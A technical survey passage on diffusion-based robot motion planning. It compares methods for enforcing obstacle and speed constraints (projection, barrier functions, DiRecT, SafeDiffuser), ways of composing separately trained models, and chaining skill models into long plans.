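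| Method | Plans clear of obstacles (broad / narrow) | Runs clear of obstacles | Score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Diffuser | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.60 / 1.60 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Soft guidance on the clean estimate | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 1.59 / 1.62 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Projection of noisy trajectories | 100% / 42% | 22% / 78% | 1.12 / 0.16 | 46 / 113 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 1.19 / 0.74 | 149 / 510 |
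| SafeDiffuser, with slack | 100% / 76% | 52% / 37% | 0.91 / 1.16 | 487 / 1,424 |
| DiRecT | 100% / 100% | 97% / 94% | 1.50 / 1.62 | 18 / 98 |

DiRecT's score fell by about 6% on the broad layout and did not fall on the narrow one. With projection, 78% of runs on the narrow layout were clear, but the score was only 0.16, so many of those runs were probably clear because the ball made little progress. Only 42% of projection's plans were clear because the solver often failed to find an allowed path within its limit of 200 iterations.

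The plans from projection and SafeDiffuser avoided every new obstacle on the broad layout, but many of them went through the walls of the maze. The constraints covered only the new obstacles and the ball's motion, while the diffusion model had learned about the walls from the recordings. Forcing the noisy trajectory into the allowed set pushed the plans away from the recordings, so they no longer reliably avoided the walls. Any requirement that isn't written as a hard constraint still depends on the learned model.

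The comparison is limited because Giaretta and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, and the original SafeDiffuser had no motion model to satisfy. SafeDiffuser also ran 256 denoising steps, compared with 32 for DiRecT and projection, which explains part of the difference in time. DiRecT and projection enforced the constraints only in the second half of denoising.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a line while avoiding six pillars and some added barriers, replanning after every four actions. All 100 DiRecT runs were safe and reached the line, at 0.69 seconds per plan. Projection was safe in 77% of runs and reached the line in 97%, soft guidance was safe in 88% and reached it in 98%, and basic SafeDiffuser was safe in 37% and reached it in 82%. The unguided planner reached the line in 96% of runs but was safe in only 6%. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible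 with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and every run started from the same position.

The multi-robot tests show what the earlier corrections contribute. DiRecT generated paths for 4 to 20 robots at once from a model trained on single robots, with 128 candidate plans for each of 100 starting arrangements. One baseline generated the plans without correction and projected them once at the end. With 20 robots on a map with a central block and the strictest speed limit, this baseline found at least one collision-free plan for 1% of the arrangements, and DiRecT found one for all of them. With the loosest speed limit, both reached 100%. In the strict case, DiRecT took 127 seconds per batch and the single projection took 10.

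On a map with two narrow corridors, with 20 robots and the strictest limit, 72% of DiRecT's plans satisfied every constraint. The solver for these tests replaces each curved obstacle edge with a straight one, solves the easier problem and repeats this five times. It penalizes violations instead of ruling them out, and it stops after a fixed number of iterations, so it can return a plan that breaks a constraint. The guarantee applies only when the last of these simplified problems is solved. On the same map, agreement with the recorded traffic pattern was 0.82 for DiRecT and 0.96 for the unguided planner.

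Convex limits are much easier to enforce. Giaretta and colleagues also tested Projected Coupled Diffusion (Luan and colleagues, 2026), which enforces speed limits by projection but treats collisions as soft penalties. On a block-pushing task where the only hard constraint was a speed limit, Projected Coupled Diffusion and DiRecT both satisfied it in every sample, while an unconstrained policy did so in 65%. Task completion was 0.89 to 0.90 for Projected Coupled Diffusion, 0.91 to 0.92 for DiRecT and 0.93 for the unconstrained policy.

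In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) guide the denoising with barrier functions and, at every step, refine the trajectory with a model predictive controller, which plans with an explicit model of the robot's motion. They interleave the two because a controller that starts from a poor diffusion plan may never converge to a safe one, as the single projection also shows. They report better safety, success rates and planning speed than existing methods in four simulated scenarios with a robot arm, three of them with moving obstacles. They also ran the planner on a physical arm.

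### Empty sets, blocked routes and crowded edges

No method can satisfy limits that contradict each other, such as the earlier pair $x\le1$ and $x\ge2$. Projecting onto one and then the other satisfies the second and violates the first by a metre. A solver with slack returns a value between 1 and 2, and the result looks like any other plan unless someone checks the slack. A solver without slack reports failure, which is more useful because the robot can then stop or ask for help.

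Barrier conditions can contradict each other even when there is plenty of allowed space. If two round obstacles overlap and a waypoint lies inside both, on the line between their centres, one condition requires a move left along the line and the other a move right. The waypoint could escape by moving perpendicular to the line, but both gradients point along it, so a perpendicular move doesn't help satisfy either condition.

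Projection can also commit a path to a blocked route. Suppose a cabinet now touches the far side of the pillar and closes the lower passage. A partly denoised path runs 0.1 metres below the pillar's centre, 0.4 metres from its lower edge and 0.6 from its upper edge. Projection therefore moves the waypoints inside the pillar to its lower side, and those inside the cabinet to the cabinet's top. Each waypoint then satisfies the constraints, but the path between the two groups cuts through the pillar. If the solver also enforces a speed limit, it may find no plan, although the upper route is open. A simple remedy is to denoise several plans from different starting noise and discard the failures. If half the starting noises lead to the upper side, a batch of ten contains at least one such plan 99.9% of the time.

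In the same example, a board 5 centimetres thick can fit between two waypoints 10 centimetres apart, so checking only the waypoints can miss a collision. The constraint therefore has to apply to the segments between waypoints, or the obstacles have to be enlarged to make up for the gaps.

Projected plans still pile up on the boundary. In the earlier reward example with $r=3$ and no penalty, the plans follow $\mathcal N(3,1)$, and projecting them once onto $x\le1$ puts 98% of them exactly at 1. Exact samples from the product of this distribution and a 0/1 constraint factor would be 0.37 metres from the boundary on average, with only 11% within 5 centimetres of it. Razmjoo and colleagues point out that this clustering leaves much of the allowed region unexplored, especially where the region is narrow. Plans on the boundary also leave the robot no room for error.

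### Safe plans and safe runs

All the guarantees so far are about the plan. If a plan clears a wall by 0.10 metres and the robot follows it with an error of up to 0.15 metres, the plan satisfies the constraint but the robot can still hit the wall. In the maze tests, every basic SafeDiffuser plan on the broad layout avoided the obstacles, but only 4% of the runs did. 3% of DiRecT's runs failed in the same way. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between planning and control.

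The usual remedy is to shrink the allowed set by the largest expected tracking error. With a required clearance of 0.15 metres, the robot in the example would stay off the wall. But if a passage is 0.25 metres wider than the robot, a margin of 0.15 metres on each side leaves no allowed plan. Driving more slowly might reduce the error to 0.10 metres, and the robot would then fit.

Giaretta and colleagues added the robot's dynamics to the constraints, which makes the plan easier to follow but cannot correct for errors in the fitted model. They found that following a whole plan without feedback was impractical even though the error per step was small, so they added a tracking controller.

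A barrier condition can also act while the robot is moving, which is its traditional use. For example, a controller might limit the speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second for every metre of distance, so a robot 0.1 metres away could approach at no more than 0.1 metres per second. This protects the robot whatever the plan, provided that the robot model and distance measurement are accurate and the motors can deliver the command. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) is an attempt to align the sampling process with the robot's motion.

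### Choosing between soft and hard treatment

A limit should be hard if no gain in reward could justify breaking it, a program can check whether the plan obeys it, and the robot has a safe fallback when no plan satisfies it. If any of these conditions fails, a soft constraint is usually better. Preferences such as smoothness or a short route fail the first condition, and limits on predicted outcomes often fail the second. Pharand and colleagues penalise pushing a box too far but don't forbid it. This is sensible because the planner only predicts how the box will move. On a physical robot, their guided planner placed 85% of the objects, compared with 37.5% for a standard diffusion policy.

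If a limit fails only the third condition, it is better to provide a fallback. A delivery robot can normally stop, but a vehicle at speed may need a separate emergency manoeuvre. A hard limit near people should also have a soft buffer outside it. For example, a hard minimum clearance of 0.15 metres combined with a soft penalty below 0.5 metres keeps most plans away from the hard limit, and the penalty weight then affects only how cautious the robot is within the allowed region.

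After choosing, we should measure the following on the same test problems, with and without the constraint:

- The share of requests for which the solver failed or used slack. These requests should count as failures when computing task success.
- The violation rate and worst violation of the plans, checked at points between the waypoints as well as on them.
- The same two figures for executed runs, together with the largest tracking error.
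- The distribution of clearances, to see whether plans pile up on the boundary.
- Task success and return over all requests, and the slowest planning time as well as the average.

If the plans satisfy the constraint but the runs violate it, the margin is too small or the tracking is poor. If both satisfy it but task success has dropped, the constraint has probably pushed the plans away from the recordings, and enforcing it on the clean estimate or later in denoising is worth trying.

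## Combining separately trained constraint and policy models

Projection and barrier methods need a limit that a program can check, but many requirements are hard to write as a formula, such as when one bowl counts as "next to" another or how a person swings a hammer. A planner has to learn these from examples and then combine the learned models. All the models in this section act on the same plan over the same stretch of time, and the planner adds their scores at run time. They differ in how much training they share, from one network with many labels to policies trained on entirely different data.

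### One network with many labels

The Decision Diffuser (Ajay et al., 2022) is a single network that receives each condition as a one-hot vector. In the block-stacking task, a condition has the form "block $i$ is above block $j$", so four blocks give twelve possible conditions. To request block 1 above block 2 above block 3, the planner combines two of these conditions with the composed score. Putting both 1s into a single vector does not work. When Ajay et al. tried this with the quadruped, the model failed to produce any gait, because no training example had such a vector.

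In the earlier block results, the planner met two height conditions about as often as one, at 60% against 58% with standard errors of about 3 points. If the two conditions had failed independently, success would have dropped to about a third. Success probably held up because the demonstrations already included towers that satisfy the combined label, even though the label itself was new. Each demonstration stacks four blocks into a tower, and six of the twelve relations hold in any such tower, although only one is labeled. Most failures probably come from stacking itself, which is equally hard under one label or two. The rearrangement task goes further from the data, because it can require two towers instead of one, and the planner did no worse there.

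The two circles have radii of 1 and 0.7, so the ring between them covers 51% of the larger circle. If the recorded paths that end inside the larger circle are spread evenly over it, a planner given only the "inside" label would end in the ring about half the time. With both labels, the planner ended there 91% of the time, so the second label clearly restrained the plan.

For the quadruped, Ajay and colleagues trained on 2,500 demonstrations of each gait and generated 1,000 trajectories per request. With one gait requested, the classifier recognised that gait in about 98% of time steps. With bounding and pacing requested together, it labelled only 1.4% of the steps as trotting, the third gait in the data, so the combination did not let in behaviour that nobody asked for. (Their table gives bounding the larger share of the time steps, while their text gives it to pacing.)

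To exclude condition $j$, they subtract its term:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\varnothing)-(\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\varnothing)\Big]$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise estimate under label $i$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the estimate without a label. The sum runs over every other label, which is a strange request if taken literally. With twelve block labels it would ask for eleven conditions at once, including both "1 above 2" and "2 above 1". The case they demonstrate is narrower: block $i$ above block $j$, and not block $j$ above block $i$. Any plan that meets the positive half meets the negative half too, so this case cannot show whether the subtraction does anything. They present it in videos, without a success rate.

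Ajay and colleagues also say the data should contain varied ways of meeting each condition, because otherwise the planner may find no plan that meets them all at once. The combined plan should consist of state-to-state moves like those in the data, because the inverse dynamics model that supplies the actions has learned only those.

### One network for each type of constraint

*Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers* uses a separate network for each type of constraint. Its solver, Diffusion-CCSP, takes a list of constraints, such as "A is in the box", "A and B do not overlap" or "A is close to B", and outputs a position and rotation for every object. The collision network takes the shapes and noisy poses of two objects and estimates the noise on both poses. The solver applies it to every pair of objects, which means six pairs for four objects and fifteen for six, so the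 same networks can handle scenes with more objects than those in training.

Separate networks need not mean separate training. The networks could each train alone, but in the experiments the training program fits them together on solved scenes, by minimising

$$\Big\|\epsilon-\sum_{c}\epsilon_{t_c}(x_k^c,u^c,k)\Big\|^2$$

Here $c$ runs over the constraints in the scene, $t_c$ is the type of constraint $c$, $x_k^c$ holds the noisy poses of the objects $c$ involves, and $u^c$ holds their shapes. The loss depends only on the sum of the networks' outputs. If two types of constraint always appear together in training, their networks can have errors of any size that cancel in the sum, and a solver that used one network without the other would then get wrong outputs. Training on scenes with varied combinations of constraints reduces this risk.

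The summed noise estimate must also stay the right size when the number of constraints changes. At high noise, the correct estimate is nearly the noisy pose itself, however many constraints apply. If an object has four constraints in training and each network supplies a quarter of the estimate, then with six constraints the sum would be 1.5 times the correct size. The implementation avoids this by averaging the networks' outputs for each object and passing the average through a shared decoder. This is sensible, but the result is no longer strictly a sum of separate scores, and one violated constraint counts for less when an object has many others.

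All constraints have weight 1. The paper gives two reasons why equal weights work. The learned energies rise steeply outside the allowed regions, and joint training already fits the networks to scenes with several constraints. A network trained alone and added later would not have the second advantage.

The tests included scenes larger than those in training:

| Task | Training examples | Objects in training | Objects in testing |
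|---|---|---|---|
| Packing triangles in a square | 30,000 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Arranging rectangles with relations such as "left of" | 30,000 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Stacking blocks stably on a shelf | 24,000 | 5–7 | 4–7 |
| Packing household objects with a robot arm | 10,000 | 3–5 | 3–6 |

Some results go slightly beyond these ranges, including one on a rectangle problem with six objects and 45 constraints. A baseline that places objects one at a time, resampling any that break a constraint, solved almost none of the six-rectangle problems. On the hardest six-object packing problems, Diffusion-CCSP found a solution within ten attempts in 60 to 80% of cases. If every problem were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 9 to 15% per attempt.

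For packing with the arm, the solver runs inside a planner that also chooses the order of the objects and the grasps. The average number of solver calls per solved problem was 1.3 with two objects, 2.0 with three, 3.0 with four, 4.4 with five and 7.3 with six. Each extra object up to the fifth multiplies the calls by about 1.5, and the sixth, which is outside the training range, multiplies them by about 1.7. The solver therefore generalises to a sixth object, though somewhat less well. These counts include calls in which the outer planner had chosen an impossible order, so they overstate the solver's failures. A call takes under 0.2 seconds when the computer solves 100 problems in parallel, so retrying is quick.

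In the paper's failure analysis, the solver ran 4,000 times on 400 rectangle problems. Constraints failed most often when they had a small allowed area, few training examples, or an allowed area in several pieces. For example, "vertically aligned" is harder than "left of". This is a problem for composition because each added constraint shrinks the region that satisfies all of them.

A single model can sometimes match or beat composed ones. StructDiffusion, a single Transformer that takes all the objects at once, did about as well as Diffusion-CCSP on triangles and generalised better to scenes with more triangles than in training. It did worse on the harder arm-packing scenes, and it could not attempt the tasks with mixed relations because it accepts only one scene-level constraint. Composition seems to matter more when the kinds of constraint vary than when only the number of objects does.

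### One energy for each set of obstacles

Potential fields are a classical way to plan around obstacles. The planner adds a function that is low at the goal to one for each obstacle that is high nearby, and the robot moves downhill on the sum. Adding an obstacle takes one more term, but the robot can get stuck in local minima, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle, where every small move leads uphill. In *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead learn an energy over whole trajectories. Their network takes the start, the goal and a list of obstacle positions, and is trained on solved planning problems. In a maze with seven concave obstacles, a classical potential planner solved 28% of problems, a diffusion planner guided by hand-written costs solved 44%, and a planner using the learned energy solved all of them.

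To handle more obstacles than in training, the planner splits them into overlapping groups, evaluates the energy once per group and adds the gradients. The maze model trained on 3,000 layouts with six square blocks each. Luo and colleagues tested it on 100 new layouts with 20 start-and-goal pairs each, and compared the sum with the same kind of model given the whole list of obstacles at once:

| Obstacles in the test | One model, all obstacles | Sum over groups | Collision checks per problem (one model / sum) |
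|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 126 / 103 |
| 8 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 230 / 148 |
| 9 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 455 / 219 |

With nine obstacles, composition by summation cut the failure rate from 4.6% to 0.5%. The uncomposed model already performed well because its obstacle encoder accepts a list of any length, and the benefit of composition became large only with three more obstacles than in training.

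These percentages describe the whole planner, which draws 20 candidate trajectories and uses a collision checker to pick a clear one. If the candidates were independent and all problems equally hard, a 99.5% success rate would require only 23% of single plans to be clear. The actual share is probably higher, but collision checks rose from 97 per problem with six obstacles to 219 with nine, which suggests that the planner rejected more candidates as obstacles were added. The gap between a single plan and the full procedure is clearer with two robot arms that share a table, even without composition. There, single plans succeeded 47% of the time. Success rose to 81% with up to ten attempts at a repair step that adds a little noise to a colliding plan and denoises it again. The full planner, with 20 candidates and five repair attempts, reached 97.7%.

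Luo and colleagues say that summing the learned energies is exact if the trajectories that satisfy a constraint are uniformly distributed, and an approximation otherwise. Their training trajectories are not uniform because they come from BIT*, a search algorithm that looks for short paths. Each learned energy therefore reflects a preference for short paths as well as the obstacles, and their formula adds the energies without removing what they share. Each energy uses classifier-free guidance with weight 2, so its score contribution is $2s_i-s_0$, where $s_0$ is the score of the prior. If $\ell_i$ is the part of $s_i$ that comes from the obstacles, then $s_i=s_0+\ell_i$ and the contribution is $s_0+2\ell_i$. Each contribution includes the prior once, so adding the contributions for two groups of obstacles counts it twice.

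Suppose the recordings favour a short passage over a long one by three to one, and both are clear of obstacles. With one model, 75% of the plans take the short passage. With two summed models the share rises to 90%, and with three to 96%, although the extra models were only supposed to account for more obstacles. The 20 candidates are therefore less varied.

Luo and colleagues report that their planner samples without fresh noise on problems like those in training and with fresh noise on composed ones. Fresh noise is better suited to summed scores, as in the earlier Gaussian example, where summing scores harmed the deterministic sampler much more.

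They also add energies from separately trained models, such as one for small blocks, one for large blocks and one for moving obstacles. To avoid ten pedestrians, they apply twice a model trained with five, but they show only example paths and no success rate. They prove that the planner finds a valid path with probability approaching 1 as the number of samples grows, because the learned distribution gives every trajectory some probability. The proof does not establish how many samples are enough.

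### Policies from different data

A policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PoCo*, combine diffusion policies for using a spatula, knife, hammer and wrench. Their data comes from simulation, from videos of people and from robots that people operated by remote control. Simulated examples are cheap but differ from reality, and robot recordings are accurate but expensive. The sensors also differ, since some policies take camera and touch images and others take point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on the objects' surfaces. The outputs are always short sequences of tool movements, so the planner can add them:

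$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_1(\tau_k,k\mid o_1)+\gamma\,\epsilon_2(\tau_k,k\mid o_2)$$

Here $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two policies' observations and $\gamma$ is the mixing weight. Wang and colleagues tune the weights by hand, using 0.1 to add a simulation-trained policy to one trained on human videos, 0.1 for hand-written costs, and 1.5 or 2 to strengthen a task label.

On real hardware, each policy had 20 trials at reaching a pin with a hammer. The trials varied the positions, added distracting objects and swapped in unfamiliar objects.

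| Policy | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Human videos | 3 |
| Robot recordings | 10 |
| Simulation | 18 |
| Human videos + robot recordings | 13 |
| Simulation + robot recordings | 20 |

Each combination beat its best single model, but only by two or three trials. Twenty successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, so the model trained in simulation could be just as good alone. The results with unfamiliar objects are more informative. The model trained in simulation succeeded in 3 of 5 trials and the one trained on robot recordings in 2 of 5, while their combination succeeded in all 5. Combining the models trained on human videos and robot recordings gave only 1 success in 5, fewer than the robot-recording model alone.

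The combination did not beat specialists in a test with all four tools. A policy trained on every tool, with the task label strengthened, succeeded in 24 of 40 trials, while policies trained for one tool each succeeded in 26. The multi-tool policy succeeded in 21 trials with the ordinary label, 20 without a label, and 22 with the label's weight set to 0.1, which is nearly the unlabelled policy. Since 22 is higher than both the labelled and unlabelled results, differences of one or two trials here are probably noise. The combination lost most clearly on the knife, where it succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the specialist succeeded in 8.

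Still, composition did far better than pooling the data. A single policy trained on both simulated point clouds and real images scored 75% lower, in relative terms, than the default system. Wang and colleagues built the pooled baseline themselves, and a better design might narrow the gap.

They also added costs to a simulated policy. A smoothness cost reduced the roughness measure from 0.027 to 0.016 but raised the violation of the workspace limits from 0.030 to 0.038. With a workspace cost, the violation was 0.022, about a quarter lower than without costs. Task success was 70% without costs and 67% in both other cases, a drop that may be due to chance. A learned policy with a soft limit therefore behaves as we would expect from the earlier one-dimensional examples.

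### When a combination beats its best member

Suppose two policies each propose a Gaussian of the same width for one coordinate of the hammer's position, and the planner gives them weights $w$ and $1-w$. The combined plan is centred on the weighted average of the two proposals. If policy A's proposals have an error variance of 1 and policy B's have an independent error variance of 4, the best weight for A is 0.8, and the combined error variance is 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than using A alone. At equal weights, adding B helps only if its error variance is less than three times A's. If both policies make the same errors, averaging them doesn't reduce the error at any weight.

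Multiplying the two policies' distributions without a weight would balance them correctly if each distribution's width matched its policy's typical error. Learned policies don't reliably have this property, because one trained on narrow data can be narrow and wrong, so it makes sense to tune the weight $\gamma$. The second policy's influence depends on the policies' relative widths as well as on $\gamma$. With equally wide policies, $\gamma=0.1$ moves the plan only 9% of the way towards the second policy. If the second policy is three times narrower, it has nine times the precision, and the same $\gamma$ moves the plan 47% of the way. Wang and colleagues found that $\gamma=0.1$ drastically improved the human-video policy in simulation, which suggests that the simulation policy was much narrower. The simulation policy was also tested in the setting it was trained in, where it succeeded 92%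 of the time alone.

The averaging can fail completely when the policies prefer different routes. If one policy always passes 10 centimetres to the left of a mug and the other always passes 10 centimetres to the right, each with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, their product is centred on the mug with a standard deviation of 2.1 centimetres. This is called mode averaging, and it happens without triggering any warning from the sampler. If both policies sometimes use both sides, the product has a peak on each side and the problem largely disappears. Diffusion models can represent both sides, which is an advantage over networks that predict a single path. In a two-dimensional landing test by Briden and colleagues, an ordinary network hit an obstacle it had to steer around in 42% of cases, compared with 2% for a diffusion model trained on the same data.

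Choosing the weight by trial and error can make the combination look better than it is. Suppose 11 weights all have a true success rate of 90%, and we test each one 20 times. The chance that at least one scores 20 out of 20 is about 76%. The chosen weight and each policy on its own should therefore be tested in new trials under the same conditions. Since the best weight depends on how confident each policy is, it may also change between tasks or even during one.

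### What each approach needs and where it breaks

| Method | What the designer trains | What the user can add later | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Diffuser | One network, on trajectories with a label for every condition | New combinations of known labels | Incompatible labels give incoherent motion; a new label needs retraining |
| Diffusion-CCSP | One network per constraint type, usually together | More objects and new mixtures of known constraints | Success falls as objects are added and as allowed regions shrink |
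| Potential-based planner | One energy network per kind of obstacle, on solved problems | More obstacles, or a model of another kind | Each added model counts the prior again |
| PoCo | One policy per data source, all with the same kind of output | Another policy or a hand-written cost | A weak, overconfident or conflicting policy can pull the plan off course |

Hand-written terms are easier to add than any of these models, but they can be much more disruptive, as Yu, Cai and colleagues found when they added two obstacles to the cube-stacking task. The learned energies of Luo and colleagues lost only half a percentage point with three extra obstacles, though in a much simpler maze and with a final collision check. A learned term's gradient is informative early in denoising because its network trained on noisy trajectories, but the term is accurate only for obstacles like those in its training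 data.

Each added model also increases planning time. The Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds to run 100 steps, each with two network evaluations. A second label would raise this to about 1.9 seconds if the network accounts for nearly all the time. Starting from the previous plan with a little noise added, instead of from pure noise, cut the number of steps to 40 without any loss in performance, which saves more time than one extra label adds. Luo and colleagues suggest letting several energies share features inside one network, but separately trained models would lose some of their independence.

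The planners that did best on problems larger than those in training could also check their candidate solutions. Diffusion-CCSP tests its stacks in a physics simulator and its arm movements with a motion planner, and the potential-based planner checks for collisions. In both, sampling with the composed score produces valid candidates often enough to find one, and the checker rejects the invalid ones. A policy like PoCo's acts without such a check, so it can violate a workspace limit included in the composition.

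All the combined models must also describe the same stretch of time. Adding a policy for picking up a hammer to one for striking with it would direct the robot to do both at once. Wang and colleagues assume that their policies produce action sequences of roughly the same length, scale and frequency, and they tested only short tool-use tasks.

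## Chaining skill models into a long plan

To use one skill after another, a planner can give each skill model its own part of the plan and make the end state of each part match the start state of the next. *Generative Skill Chaining* (GSC; Mishra, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot arms, and several later planners build on it.

In one task from Generative Skill Chaining (GSC), a box lies beyond the arm's reach and a hook lies within it. The robot picks up the hook, pulls the box closer, puts the hook down and picks up the box. This ordered list of skills and objects is the task skeleton. Given the skeleton, GSC searches for the continuous parameters, such as where to grip the hook and how far to pull. These choices depend on one another, because a grip in the middle of the handle may be fine for lifting the hook but leave too little of it extended to reach the box.

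### One model per skill

Each skill model is a diffusion model of the joint distribution of the state $x$ before the skill, the skill's parameters $a$ and the state $x'$ after it. The state contains the positions, orientations and sizes of all the objects. For picking and placing, the parameters are a position relative to an object and a rotation of the gripper. For pushing and pulling, they are where to set the hook down, its direction and how far to move it.

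Mishra and colleagues collected around 5,000 training transitions by trying random parameters in simulation and keeping the attempts that worked. Because the data contains only successes, the joint distribution $q(x,a,x')$ also describes when a skill is usable. We can fix $x$ to sample parameters and their predicted effects, or fix $x'$ to sample starting states and parameters that lead there.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the Decision Diffuser's design, in which an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, did not perform well for skills. A small error in a sampled state gives the inverse model a transition unlike those in its training data, and the resulting errors accumulate along the chain.

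### Two skills and one shared state

Suppose the pick has the model $q_1(x_0,a_1,x_1)$ and the pull has the model $q_2(x_1,a_2,x_2)$. The state $x_1$, with the hook in the gripper, belongs to both. Multiplying the two models would count it twice, much as multiplying conditional models counts the prior twice. The chain rule of probability avoids this by using the pull model only for what happens after $x_1$:

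$$p(x_0,a_1,x_1,a_2,x_2)=q_1(x_0,a_1,x_1)\,q_2(a_2,x_2\mid x_1)=\frac{q_1(x_0,a_1,x_1)\,q_2(x_1,a_2,x_2)}{q_2(x_1)}$$

The denominator $q_2(x_1)$ is the marginal distribution of starting states in the recorded pulls, over all parameters and outcomes. The formula assumes that the result of the pull depends on $x_1$ and not on how the pick produced it, which is reasonable if the state contains everything relevant.

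We can also build the plan from the other end, using the full pull model and only the part of the pick model that leads to $x_1$. The numerator stays the same, but the denominator is $q_1(x_1)$. The two versions would agree if picks left the hook in exactly the states from which pulls start. They usually differ, because a pick can succeed with grips that are useless for pulling.

Taking gradients of the logarithms turns the forward version into a sum and a difference of scores:

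$$\nabla\log p=\nabla\log q_1(x_0,a_1,x_1)+\nabla\log q_2(x_1,a_2,x_2)-\nabla\log q_2(x_1)$$

The subtracted term affects only the entries for $x_1$. The backward version subtracts $\nabla\log q_1(x_1)$ instead.

### The dependency factor

A hook with a 40-centimetre handle shows how the two versions differ. Grip positions are measured from the free end. In the recordings, pulls worked only with grips in the first 10 centimetres. In today's scene, the first 5 centimetres are under a rack, so the gripper can reach only from 5 to 40 centimetres. For now, we leave out the goal and assume that grips are spread evenly over the range each model allows.

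The forward version takes its grips from the pick model, so only 14% of them are in the range that suits the pull. The backward version takes its grips from the pull model, and half of them are under the rack. The usable grips, between 5 and 10 centimetres, are those that fit both models.

GSC therefore mixes the two versions with a dependency factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Mishra and colleagues use each network's output for $x_1$ in place of the marginal's score. Call these outputs $g_1$ and $g_2$. In the forward version, the score for $x_1$ becomes $g_1+g_2-g_2=g_1$, and in the backward version it becomes $g_2$. The mixture is

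$$\gamma\,g_1+(1-\gamma)\,g_2$$

At $\gamma=1$, the earlier skill alone determines the shared state, and the plan is short-sighted. In the paper's example, a robot must push a box under a rack, and the plan ignored the requirements of the later push. At $\gamma=0$, the later skill alone determines the shared state, and the model generated object positions that were inconsistent with the start. The paper illustrates both failures with example plans, without success rates, and uses $\gamma=0.5$. At that value the shared state in the hook example follows $\sqrt{q_1(x_1)\,q_2(x_1)}$, which is zero wherever either model is zero, so every plan uses a grip between 5 and 10 centimetres.

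The formula in the main text keeps a share $\gamma$ of the earlier skill's output, but the pseudocode in the appendix subtracts that share from the sum, which swaps the roles of the two skills. The two versions agree at $\gamma = 0.5$, but anyone implementing the method with another value should check the direction of $\gamma$.

Replacing the marginal's score with a network output is an approximation. Suppose $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, and we fix the start $x_0$ at 0 and the goal $x_2$ at 2. The shared state $x_1$ then has an exact mean of 0.98 and variance of 0.22. Averaging the two outputs gives a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36, so the shared state is too close to the average recording and varies too much.

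Averaging also means that a stitched update is generally not the gradient of any log-probability. In a true gradient, a change in $x_1$ would affect the score of $a_1$ as strongly as a change in $a_1$ affects the score of $x_1$, but averaging halves only the second effect.

### Sampling all the skills at once

The main alternative is to search. *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy, a success estimator and a dynamics model for each skill. Its planner samples many sequences of parameters near the policies' suggestions, predicts the resulting states, and scores each sequence by the product of the estimated success probabilities. It then samples again around the best sequences. The score is a product rather than a sum because one failed skill ruins the task. Ten skills with success probabilities of 0.9 have a 35% chance of all succeeding, while nine skills at 1 and one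 at 0 have no chance, although both sets of probabilities sum to 9.

This search rolls the plan forward from the start, so errors in the predicted states accumulate, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. GSC denoises the whole plan together:

1. Draw random noise for the full list $x_0,a_1,x_1,\dots,a_K,x_K$, where $K$ is the number of skills in the skeleton.
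2. Run each skill's network on its own three entries and add the outputs into one composed score.
3. At each shared state, subtract the mixture of the two neighbours' marginal scores.
4. Add the gradient of any extra constraint, computed on the clean estimate.
5. Take an ordinary denoising step with the resulting score.
6. Repeat from step 2, keeping the start and any known part of the goal fixed.

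Mishra and colleagues used 128 denoising steps for most tasks. An eight-skill plan then needs 1,024 network evaluations, but the eight evaluations within a step can run in parallel. Each network receives only its own part of the plan, so the influence of the goal moves back by one skill per step. For an eight-skill plan, 128 steps are plenty for that influence to reach the first skill, although late corrections can't change a nearly settled plan much.

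A toy test shows how joint sampling resolves a choice. The state is a point in the plane. One model has learned moves from a square to either of two circles, and another has learned moves from the lower circle to a second square. The first model uses both circles when sampled alone, but sampling the two models together produces paths that go through the lower circle. Similarly, in the hook task, a pick could suit either pushing or pulling, and the next skill in the skeleton determines which one it must suit.

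### Longer chains and the Bethe factorisation

For a plan of any length, the planner multiplies all the local models and divides once by the marginal of each shared state. Let $y_1,\dots,y_M$ be the overlapping pieces of the plan and $x_i$ its individual variables. Mishra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning*, write the general rule as

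$$p(\tau)=\frac{\prod_{j=1}^{M}p(y_j)}{\prod_i p(x_i)^{d_i-1}},\qquad \nabla\log p(\tau)=\sum_{j}\nabla\log p(y_j)+\sum_i(1-d_i)\nabla\log p(x_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of pieces that contain $x_i$. In a chain, a variable in only one piece has $d_i=1$ and needs no correction, while a variable shared by two pieces has $d_i=2$ and is divided out once. This is the Bethe factorisation, named after an approximation from physics.

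The pieces can also be segments of a path, all generated by one local model and joined where they overlap. With segments of 64 positions and overlaps of 16, five segments give a plan of $5\times64-4\times16=256$ positions, four times as long as any training example. A planner trained on single-room crossings could plan a route through five rooms this way.

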